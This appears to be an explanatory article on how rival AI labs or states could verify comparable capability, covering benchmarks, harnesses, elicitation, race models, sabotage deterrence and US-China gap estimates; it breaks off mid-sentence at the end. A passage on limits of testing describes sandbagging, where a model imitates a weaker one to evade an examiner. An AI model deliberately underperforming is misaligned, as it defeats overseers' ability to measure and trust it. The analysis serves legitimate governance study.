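# Verifying comparable AI capability between rival laboratories or states without a shared measure

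## What would it mean to verify that two rivals have comparable AI?

Verifying that two rivals have comparable AI means showing, in a way both accept, that neither's best model is far ahead of the other's. The rivals may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each might want that assurance before slowing down, sharing a warning or giving up a plan to strike first. Cold War governments could count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", and they judge existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and frequently wrong. No pair of rivals has yet agreed on a test, an inspector or a unit of measurement.

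### Models, training runs and tests

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. GPT-5 was one when OpenAI released it in 2025, but newer models have since passed it. Developers produce such a model in a *training run*, a very large computation in which the model learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that much calculation, and 50,000 such chips would take a little over three weeks.

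*Capability* here means what a model can do when testers give it good tools, good prompts and enough computing time, not what it does in ordinary use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that fails a test may therefore still have the capability, just as someone who answers in English may still speak fluent French.

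Testers usually measure capability with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, a model's score is the share of software-engineering tasks it solves. A benchmark's questions sometimes appear in a model's training data, which inflates the score, so some testers use a *held-out benchmark*, whose questions they keep secret.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test, and it can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but still strong example. In a first test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows (memory errors that an attacker can use to take over a program). A second team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

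Those tools belong to the *harness*, the software, tools and memory that a model has during a test (many papers call it a scaffold). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic sells. In the standard harness, the best and worst of six leading models were 4.9 points apart, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice that gap. These figures come from leaderboards, not a controlled experiment, but the effect is large enough to worry anyone comparing two rivals.

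### What a measurement regime needs

A *measurement regime* consists of an agreed quantity, an agreed instrument, rules of access and someone to settle disputes. When two boxers weigh in to show that they are in the same weight class, the quantity is weight in kilograms, the instrument is the official scale, the rules set who may watch, and an official settles disputes.

States have managed this with weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed a radiation detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. There is no such detector for AI, and research on reading a model's inner workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

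The first difficulty is defining what to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities and that these capabilities are "jagged", meaning that the same system does well on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks, which a single number hides.

Many tests exist, but rivals would have to agree on much more than a list of questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) to examine when a ranking can be trusted. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold whichever harness the tester picks, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Where the problem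 was too few harnesses, even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the score by only about 0.1.

Two rivals can test their models with a shared harness, or each can bring its own. A shared harness can suit one model better than the other, even though it seems fair. If each party brings its own, the test comes closer to capability as defined above, since each model performs at its best. But each party must then either expose its harness as well as its model or ask the rival to take the harness on trust.

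Outsiders also lack access to the systems they would need to compare, and they know especially little about those that companies use only internally. *Confidential computing* uses hardware that hides a program's data while running it and proves which program ran. It might allow a test in which the examiner never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this arrangement as partly possible already, but says its secrecy would probably not hold against every state.

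There is also no judge, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes how hard it is to find a third party that everyone trusts. It suggests hardware as a partial substitute. Expert estimates of what it would take to make hardware good enough for states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary expects it to include an exchange of testing practices, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Experts quoted in VOA's *US,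 China plan AI incident channel* expect something closer to a procedure for reporting incidents. An exchange of testing practices would be useful, but it would fall far short of an agreed test.

### Compliance, estimation and acknowledgement

*Monitoring* means collecting evidence about a rival, and *verification* means judging from that evidence that some claim is true. People use "verification" for at least three different tasks, and a method that works well for one may be useless for the others.

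One kind of verification is checking compliance with a limit. If a treaty forbade any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for chips and what ran on them, but they wouldn't need to measure capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers this kind of verification for rules on models, data and code. But two parties can both obey the limit and still be far apart in capability. Compute is only a *proxy*, an observable stand-in for a capability that nobody can observe, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that methods have become two to six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if one party's methods are a year ahead, its rival would need two to six times as much compute to match its results.

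Estimating a rival's level is another job. Intelligence services and companies' strategy teams do this, and the rival need not consent or even know. For weapons, states have relied on *national technical means* (their own satellites, sensors and intercepts), which work without entering the rival's territory. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inference from how a rival deploys its models, along with cyber espionage, spies, leaks and whistleblowers. It also warns that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than released ones.

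Getting both sides to acknowledge that their levels are close is a different matter again. Imagine that analysts in Washington and in Beijing each conclude, correctly, that the two countries are level. Neither government knows that the other has reached this conclusion, and neither can show its evidence without exposing a source. Two accurate estimates have settled nothing *between* them. Acknowledgement needs evidence that each party can put in front of the other and that the other has some reason to believe. (It can also go wrong in the opposite direction: two governments could declare themselves level because the declaration suits them both.)

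Most verification proposals are designed to check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly enough to include test results, but its list of what could be verified (compute capacity, protocols, data use, location and field of application) does not include level of capability.

### Comparable by what margin?

*Comparable capability* is the two-sided claim that neither party's best model is ahead of the other's by more than a stated margin. If the parties are North and South, the true levels of their best models are N and S, and the margin is m, then the claim is that N − S ≤ m *and* S − N ≤ m. If the claim omitted either inequality, one party would have no assurance that the other is not ahead by more than m.

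The margin for calling two systems comparable has to be wider than the noise of the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings. The model scored 0.733 (11 tasks) on the first run and 0.867 (13 tasks) on the second. A ten-point margin would have been too narrow to count these two runs of the same model as comparable. Fifteen tasks is a very small test, and a longer one would give steadier scores, but every test has some noise.

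A margin also presupposes a single scale, and here the choice of skills takes over. The figures below are invented.

| | North's model | South's model | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 70 | North by 20 |
| Scientific reasoning | 70 | 75 | South by 5 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 65 | South by 25 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 66.7 | 70 | South by 3.3 |
| **Average, weights 50/25/25** | 72.5 | 70 | North by 2.5 |
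| **Average, weights 70/20/10** | 81 | 70.5 | North by 10.5 |

Take a margin of five points. With equal weights the parties are comparable and South leads slightly. If programming counts for half, they are still comparable but North leads. If programming counts for 70%, perhaps because the parties care most about AI that can speed up AI research, North is well ahead and the claim fails. Nothing about either model has changed. (South's average hardly moves, because its model is about equally good at everything; the more uneven a model, the more its "level" depends on who chose the weights.)

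Rivals could avoid having to agree on weights by requiring the two models to score within the margin of each other on *every* skill. The models would then also be within the margin on any weighted average, since an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. In the example, this would require a margin of 25 points, which is too wide to reassure either side, and the rivals would still have to agree on which skills to include.

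Points on a scale also mean little to a minister or a board, so people often give the *capability gap in months*, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. If North had a model at South's present level four months ago, the gap is four months. Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese models often use this unit, and they differ. The gap still depends on which skills are measured and how they are weighted. It also depends on when models were developed, which is hard to establish because a developer may have used a model internally for some time before outsiders first saw it.

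### "At least" and "at most"

Even if the parties could settle all of this, watching North's model solve a very hard problem would show South's experts only that North has at least that much capability. No further demonstration could show that North has no more than it has displayed.

Tests may understate North's AI capability for two reasons. First, the tested model may be able to do more than anyone has got it to do, as was the case with GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. Second, North may own a better model that isn't being tested.

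In the notation above, South has a fair idea of its own level, S, and wants to know whether N ≤ S + m. It sees only a demonstrated level, n, from which it can conclude that N ≥ n. If n is larger than S + m, South learns that it is behind by more than the margin. If n is smaller, N could still exceed S + m, so the demonstration cannot confirm what South hoped to establish, that it is not behind by more than the margin.

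Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of part of this for an examiner who sees only a model's answers. The examiner can establish that a model draws some distinction, because a model that cannot tell two questions apart has to answer both the same way. Without the model's cooperation, however, the examiner cannot establish that it *lacks* a distinction, because a model that perceives more than its examiner can imitate a weaker model exactly and go undetected. The proof assumes an idealised model with no memory from one question to the next, and does not address whether a real model could sustain the imitation. *Deliberate underperformance*, often called sandbagging, covers both a model that imitates a weaker one and a developer who arranges for a low score.

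This rules out proof, which is a high standard, but it leaves room for weaker evidence. If a capable team has spent months trying to get a skill out of a model and failed, most people would count that as some evidence that the skill is absent, though Barnett and Thiergart do not think a failed test is strong evidence by itself. But such testing covers only the model being tested and cannot rule out a second, better one. Checks on a rival's public products cannot rule that out either, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, they would not reveal large systems that the rival runs in private. Evidence that North's capability is at most a given level has to come from outside the test: from how many chips North has, what it ran on them, and whether anyone who works there would say if the list were incomplete.

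## Why does it matter whether rivals know that they are level?

Finding out how capable a rival's best AI is would be expensive and intrusive. The usual explanation of what rivals would gain from it comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to settle their disputes without fighting. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could divide whatever they are quarrelling over in line with the likely result and avoid those losses.

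One of Fearon's answers is that governments have *private information* about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In an invented example, North and South are disputing something worth 100, North would win a war three times in four, and each would lose 10 by fighting. North can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from a war and South can expect 25 − 10 = 15, so both would prefer any deal that gives North between 65 and 85. But if South wrongly believes that the two are level, it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. North won't take less than 65 and South won't take less than 40, but there is only 100 to share. North can't fix this by announcing that it is stronger, because it would have reason to announce that even if it were weak.

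Something like this may have happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, and Fearon cites a historian who suspected that Japanese secrecy was partly responsible. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of the army's strength.

Fearon's other answer is that a government may be unable to make a believable promise about what it will do later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both answers to a race for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) and presents the lack of believable promises as the greater danger. A test showing that North and South are level today would correct South's mistake about North's strength, but South still wouldn't know how North will behave if it pulls ahead next year.

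Rivals are probably more likely to misjudge their relative strength with AI than they were with missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that two sides could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning, and that one might not know the other had already hacked its systems.

### Hiding, boasting and bluffing

A leader has reasons to hide its lead. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this secrecy prevented a race because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. In AI, a state also has reason to appear slower than it is if it expects its rival to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

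A leader may also want to show its strength to deter others. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as such displays. A follower may bluff, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did in 1957 when he boasted about his missile production. He did so partly in the hope that the Americans would give up the race, but they built missiles faster.

These incentives make a rival's statements nearly useless as evidence. A leader that fears attack and a follower with nothing to hide will both report modest results. Demonstrations are better evidence, since nobody can fake a hydrogen bomb explosion, but they show only the minimum strength of the side giving them, and a nervous rival wants to know the maximum.

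Companies have mixed motives too, since they want to impress investors and customers without helping competitors copy them. Some also have safety policies that depend on their rivals' progress, so a wrong guess about a competitor could change how careful they are.

### Does knowing the rival's level make a race safer?

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that better information about rivals' capabilities mostly does not help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that its AI works and a 20% chance of a disaster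 that ruins everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone, under different assumptions about who knows what. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

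| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any levels | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team can be unsure of its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, researchers can know exactly what staff and money they have without knowing how hard AI is to build. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rival's as well roughly doubles the danger when µ is 3, but makes the race safer when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate.

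A team that knows only its own level cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. If a team also knows its rival's level, it cuts corners when the rival is close behind, which can easily happen even when both teams are strong.

The table averages over all the gaps that chance might produce. In the model, the outcome is much worse for rivals who learn that they are level. The leader's safety equals the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so if a test shows both teams that there is no gap, safety is zero and disaster is certain. If the same two teams had known only their own capabilities, they might have taken every precaution (with e at 1, any team with a capability of 2 or more does so).

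That result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a state's chance of winning grows with its lead. The leading state's chance is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99.8% when m is 60. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

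With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both states' capability levels is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so a state that knows its rival is close gains little from skipping precautions and stops skipping them. It is unclear whether AI development is decisive in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a technology improves on an existing one, as much recent AI does, and low decisiveness where progress depends on a search for new ideas.

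The model's creators illustrate it with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own into orbit less than four months later, so a small and visible gap sped up the race. Most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and most have not tried to catch up. Ignorance of the gap did more harm when the gap was large. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project during the Second World War, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because they were picked to illustrate it and the satellite race had little to do with the kind of shared disaster that it describes.

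Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests that closeness does not always make a race more dangerous. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in that model lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Presumably a state that is far behind and dreads its rival's victory has little to lose by taking risks. If so, learning that they are level might calm bitter rivals, whose races cause the most concern.

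### What if a catastrophe is worse than losing?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a victory by the bitterest enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, drops this assumption. It also gives two states a simpler choice. Each can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the gain from winning safely, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

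Depending on C and the size of the gap, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it were sure that the other would, but would race otherwise.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. (The word refers here to racing, not to a military attack.)

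Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, but their formulas give a more detailed picture. The table assumes that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that the stronger state will probably win (σ = 0.1).

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Only a race is stable | A mutual pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | C above 1.6 |
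| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | C above 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | C above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A mutual pause is easiest to reach when the states are exactly level. If C is 2, level states can keep to a pause, but states with a gap of 0.1 can't. The laggard would raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader paused, and the leader, expecting this, races too.

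States that are level still have to trust each other. Until C reaches about 8.9, each would race if it expected the other to, so a rumour could end the pause. With a gap of 0.1, that danger ends when C reaches 4.3. Parity makes a pause possible at lower stakes than any other gap does, but the pause then depends on trust over a wider range of stakes.

This model cannot show whether *knowing* about parity helps, because both states in it know the gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause more stable, in line with the older result, but they leave that for later work.

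The models disagree largely because they give rivals different choices. When rivals can choose only how much safety to give up, close rivals give up more. When they can also stop, and fear a catastrophe more than defeat, being level can help them stop. No rival in these models can sign an enforceable agreement or lie about its level, though agreements and lies are the main reasons for wanting verification. Armstrong and colleagues mention that an agreement could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs. Their result seems to be a good argument against publishing everyone's level and then letting the race continue, but a weaker one against verifying levels as part of a deal to slow down.

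### Threatening sabotage

A government that fears falling behind could also attack its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat as a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. It begins with spying on developers and moves on to secret attacks, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers spoil a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They believe this deterrence already exists by default, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three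 to five times as long as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

They don't think it will stay stable without help. They want states to say openly how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model.

MAIM requires each side to notice when the other is about to pull far ahead, though the two don't have to be exactly level. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can notice this. He argues that spies can most easily count chips, computing power and data centres, but that a better algorithm or more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in 2025 for roughly this reason. Arnold also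 expects progress to come in sudden bursts, perhaps too quickly for anyone to detect and interpret. Spies would have many places to watch, since he counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. The spying could itself start a crisis, because a state that catches a spy inside its best laboratory can't easily tell whether the spy came to check on its progress or to steal its work.

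Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new design that did bring China close. A state that fears being attacked by mistake may then decide to attack first, and its rival can reason the same way.

### How often would an alarm be false?

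Most of a fairly good warning system's alarms can be false when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is near some dangerous threshold. An intelligence agency has an indicator, such as a jump in electricity use at a group of data centres, that raises an alarm 90% of the time when the rival is near the threshold and 10% of the time when it is not.

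In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near the threshold in 50, and the indicator would raise an alarm in 45 of those. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Of the 140 alarms, 45 would be real, so the chance that the rival is near the threshold after an alarm is 45/140, or about 32%.

Roughly two alarms in three are false, yet a government might still act on one. If it thinks that missing a real threat would be more than about twice as bad as a needless attack (95 divided by 45 is 2.1), it would conclude from a simple comparison of expected harms that it should attack. Anyone who believes that a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent defeat will think the ratio is far higher.

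A second indicator of the same quality would raise the 32% to about 81%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. A new consumer service, for instance, might increase both electricity use and chip purchases, in which case the second indicator would add very little.

Concealment makes the indicator less reliable whether or not it raises an alarm. If the rival hides its work well enough to cut the hit rate from 90% to 50%, an alarm means only a 21% chance that the rival is near the threshold. The chance that it is near the threshold when there is no alarm rises from about 0.6% to 2.8%.

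Verification could help by lowering the starting estimate. If an agreed test, together with some check for hidden models, convinced the agency that this estimate should be 1% instead of 5%, the same alarm would raise it only to about 8%. Officials would then have a better reason to call the rival before doing anything else.

### Can a state deter what it can't see?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the *red line*, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to detect the crossing, and both must understand where the line is. The other four concern the threat. The state making it must have the means and the will to carry it out, the rival must stand to lose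 more from it than it would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must care about such losses.

MIRI's main complaint is about the red line that Hendrycks has proposed at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step looks like a clear violation. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign government watching from a distance will have even more trouble.

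MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage lets a state demand inspections. But the state can't credibly threaten a dangerous project unless it can recognise one, and it may need the inspections to do that. It could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one if something goes wrong. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a rival, which may not be much of a deterrent if the rival could gain world domination. It would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres,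 which outsiders can observe more easily. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, question why a state would give in to a threat of sabotage. A state that gives in stops its AI programme, and a state that ignores the threat loses its programme to sabotage, so it may be about as badly off either way. They also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

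Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote these criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and reply that most of them apply to any race for superintelligence, because states would spy on each other, misread what they saw and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that MAIM at least asks states to explain their intentions, respond in steps and work towards inspections. They answer the RAND argument by saying that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else.

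The reply argues convincingly that Arnold's two mistakes could happen whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, but it doesn't follow that MAIM makes them less harmful. A clearly explained ladder gives a wrongly accused state a chance to respond before a missile strike. But official approval of sabotage may make the first steps easier to take, and a state that makes a false accusation won't know it is false. Hendrycks and Khoja only partly break MIRI's circle. They start with ordinary espionage and build pressure for inspections on it. That works if the espionage is good enough to start with, and Arnold disputes that it is.

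Governments also might not go this far. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to similar doubts by saying that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare for such operations, and that analysts in both countries already understand the stakes.

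Some critics also ask whether either side could gain a decisive lead, given that American and Chinese models seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one, so the present gap is a poor guide to the future. They say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, but MIRI considers it plausible that the process would be too quick for a rival to identify and respond to. Rivals who compared their levels every few weeks would probably have time to react if the process took months, but if it took days, they could be level at one comparison and one of them could have an insurmountable lead by the next.

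## How far apart are American and Chinese models, and why do the answers differ?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two months and a year behind the best American ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, so anyone planning a pause would care whether that lead is two months or eight. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

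Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone can download and run it. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through an interface the developer controls. Some estimates compare China with the United States and others compare open models with closed ones, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the two gaps are very similar.

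The most detailed comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results would make V4 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, placed that model level with GPT-5.2, then six months old.

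Two other estimates cover only cyber skills, such as breaking into software. They come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a much wider range, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

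| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI reads them | The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, four fields | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese with best American model, day by day | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
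| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open with best closed model | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| CNAS, as translated by Huxiu | Chinese with American AI in general | 3 to 12 months |

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI's method, *item response theory*, comes from school testing. Suppose two pupils each get 70%, but on different exams. The one who sat the harder exam is probably better, but it's hard to tell which exam was harder without knowing how good the pupils were. Item response theory estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the full table of who got which question right. In CAISI's version, the models are the pupils and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

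Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), it has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73% if capability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. This is a one-parameter statistical model because it lets tasks differ only in difficulty.

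The formula is easier to use with odds. A model that succeeds three times for every failure has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of success. Here the odds are e^(θ − δ), so if we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, δ cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The better model's odds are therefore the same multiple of the weaker model's odds on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the May report, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The gap of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as good. (The May report describes the scale slightly differently, with 200 points tripling the odds, which would make the factor between 12 and 13.)

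| Chance that V4 solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

A benchmark full of easy tasks would make these two models look nearly equal, and so would one on which both almost always fail.

The scores are comparable only if the models are tested under similar conditions. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness for tasks that involve using software, and the same budget of *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The budget was a million tokens on two of the benchmarks and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Tokens a model wrote counted in full toward the budget, while those it read counted for much less.

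Three of the nine benchmarks were mathematics competitions, so a plain average would have made mathematics a third of the total. CAISI instead gave equal weight to its five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. In raw percentages, this weighting widens V4's average gap behind GPT-5.5 from 14 points to 20.

### Where two months becomes eight

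Most of the gap that CAISI found comes from three tests, which head this table.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
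| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the first three and by an average of 4 on the other six. DeepSeek's report features none of those three. (It could hardly have featured PortBench, which CAISI keeps to itself.)

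One explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are both held out, though a few outsiders may have seen the ARC puzzles. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to raise public scores.

I don't think — 

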